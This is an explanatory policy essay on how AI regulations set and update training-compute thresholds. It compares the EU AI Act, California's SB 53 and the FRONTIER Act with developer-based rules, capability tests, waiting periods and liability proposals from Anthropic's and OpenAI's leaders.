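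The bill sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review that threshold at least every two years, and any change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If a review came after two years and the change took effect half a year later, the computation needed for a fixed ability would have fallen about 16-fold, assuming the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

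The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction does protect developers from an agency that wants to expand its own reach. But if a model trained with 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring such models under the law.

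The European Commission can raise or lower its training-compute threshold, and *Article 51* of the AI Act requires it to do so when an update is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might require an update. The Commission makes the change by "delegated act", a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six.

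The Commission has not yet used the power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that prioritized a review of the compute threshold and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. As of April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the threshold is still 10²⁵.

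Bertuzzi reports that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods are a reason to lower it, and a faster procedure for updating the threshold would not settle which way to move it.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. It would have to pass a new law, which would normally take effect the following January, so the earliest ordinary revision would come in 2028.

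Researchers and companies have recommended more modest measures than these procedures. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a review at least once a year. An annual review is frequent enough for a threefold change if the agency can act on it promptly, but the framework doesn't specify how long the agency should take to act.

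### Lines that move by themselves

A law could avoid repeated decisions by including a formula. The simplest is a fixed schedule, such as a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold every year:

Threshold after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3^*t*

After four years the limit would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would know every future value in advance, which would help them plan data centres years ahead. But if efficiency improved only 1.9-fold a year, the right figure would be 7.7 × 10²⁴, more than six times higher. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss was nearly flat for years and then steep, which is a reason not to trust any smooth curve.

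A limit that falls on a schedule would also soon apply to small developers. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP will cost about $350,000 in 2030, which many universities could afford. By then, anyone might also be able to get the ability the limit is meant to control by downloading a free model. The supercomputer limits stopped being useful when the ability they controlled became that easy to get.

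#### A share of the largest run

A relative threshold could cover every training run at least a tenth as large as the largest so far. It would always apply to a fairly small group of leading developers, and regulators wouldn't have to forecast how large future runs will be. BIS already uses a relative limit for chip shipments to China, which works because each exporter knows its own sales.

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows the size of the largest training run. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but if the threshold were known to be a tenth of the largest run, publishing a threshold of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reveal that some company had trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

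The threshold would also rise whenever a company set a new record for training compute, whether or not the models this exempted were safe. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and five times as much next year, the threshold would go from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller rival could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP under supervision this year and an equally dangerous one without supervision next year.

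#### The best open-weight model

BIS's repealed control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, tied its threshold to the best model anyone could download. The reasoning is the same as for the supercomputer floor, since there is little point in refusing to export what the buyer can get for free. But the threshold might not have moved for some time. If Kimi K2.5 had been the best open-weight model, developers could have matched it with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the basic threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stayed in place.

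The case for raising a threshold as open models improve is much weaker for domestic safety rules than for export controls. If someone publishes an open-weight model that can help design a biological weapon, an export control on closed models with the same ability achieves little, but a company that offers such a model to millions of customers should still have to test it and install safeguards. A threshold that rose with the best open model would release the company from these duties just when the danger had become more widespread. It would also let any developer, in China or elsewhere, raise another country's legal threshold by publishing a strong model.

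### Rules based on the developer

Some proposals focus less on the model and more on the company that develops it. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach and suggest that rules could apply once a company's spending on AI research reaches a threshold such as $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. A rule triggered by a particular model's training compute can miss both.

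Recent proposals mostly combine a developer test with a compute threshold.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Developer test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, heaviest duties | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
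| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

Whether a bill joins its tests for a large developer with "and" or "or" matters a great deal. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research over three years and sold nothing would fail the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, so it would not count as a large developer and would escape the yearly outside audit, among other duties. Anthropic's version, which uses "or", would cover the laboratory because of its spending. "Or" is the better choice because a model can do harm inside the company that built it, even if the company sells nothing.

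Developer-based rules can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. This seems a minor problem at present, because the first developer to reach a new level of ability is almost always a very large spender. The problem grows with time, because better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given ability about 4.5-fold a year. An ability that takes a $140 million training run in 2026 would take a run of about $1.6 million in 2029. A spending threshold therefore covers the first developers to reach an ability but misses later ones. That may be acceptable if the first developers' tests reveal the danger early enough for others to prepare, but later developers would still be free to ignore the results.

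Other companies could also carry some of the duties. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A cloud provider can see a large training run even when the customer's revenue is too low for a revenue test to cover it.

### Rules based on tested ability

A rule based on what a model can do would not go out of date when training became more efficient. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would give the federal government access to such models for testing. The director of the National Security Agency would share voluntary guidance with developers, who would not need approval to release a model.

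The definition is somewhat circular, because a developer may have to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. Careful companies would test anyway, but a careless company that skipped testing could honestly say it had never seen the dangerous ability. Regulators would still need an easy first measure to decide which developers must test their models.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model's release if the results were bad enough. Anthropic's framework adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

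Amodei then moved further from limiting compute. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Parekh's (2026) two-part commentary, *AI*, Amodei suggested either limiting the computation used to make models more capable or blocking models that reach set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. In November he favoured blocking such models, with a qualified agency in charge, because this rewards companies for making models safer and not only for slowing down.

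That is a good argument against a compute cap, which sets the same limit for careful and reckless developers. Amodei also runs a company that such a cap would restrict, though his alternative would also burden it. The November proposals would let the government stop internal training runs as well as releases.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists these thresholds among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The September essay was better received, at least by other technology executives. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who backed it within hours.

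OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a related idea on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards prove effective. In effect, this is another limit that adjusts automatically, with safety as the second measure. Parekh points out that they name no government role or means of enforcement.

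All these plans depend on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI published earlier that year because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic largely agrees, calling the field of AI evaluation "young" and acknowledging that there is no mature system of independent evaluators. A poor test can also be worse than a crude count of FLOP, because a developer can cite a passing score as evidence that its model is safe.

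#### Waiting periods and liability

Amodei's speed limit would be set in days instead of compute. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer.

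A waiting period is easy to measure in days, and better algorithms don't shorten it. But someone has to decide when a model is "significantly more capable", so the rule also needs a measure of ability. The length of the wait is also open to dispute. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months.

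Liability for harm needs no threshold, so unlike the size-based rules, it would apply to a developer whose model was far below every compute threshold. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it gives companies strong enough incentives by itself. Courts award damages only after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might have too little money to pay for it.
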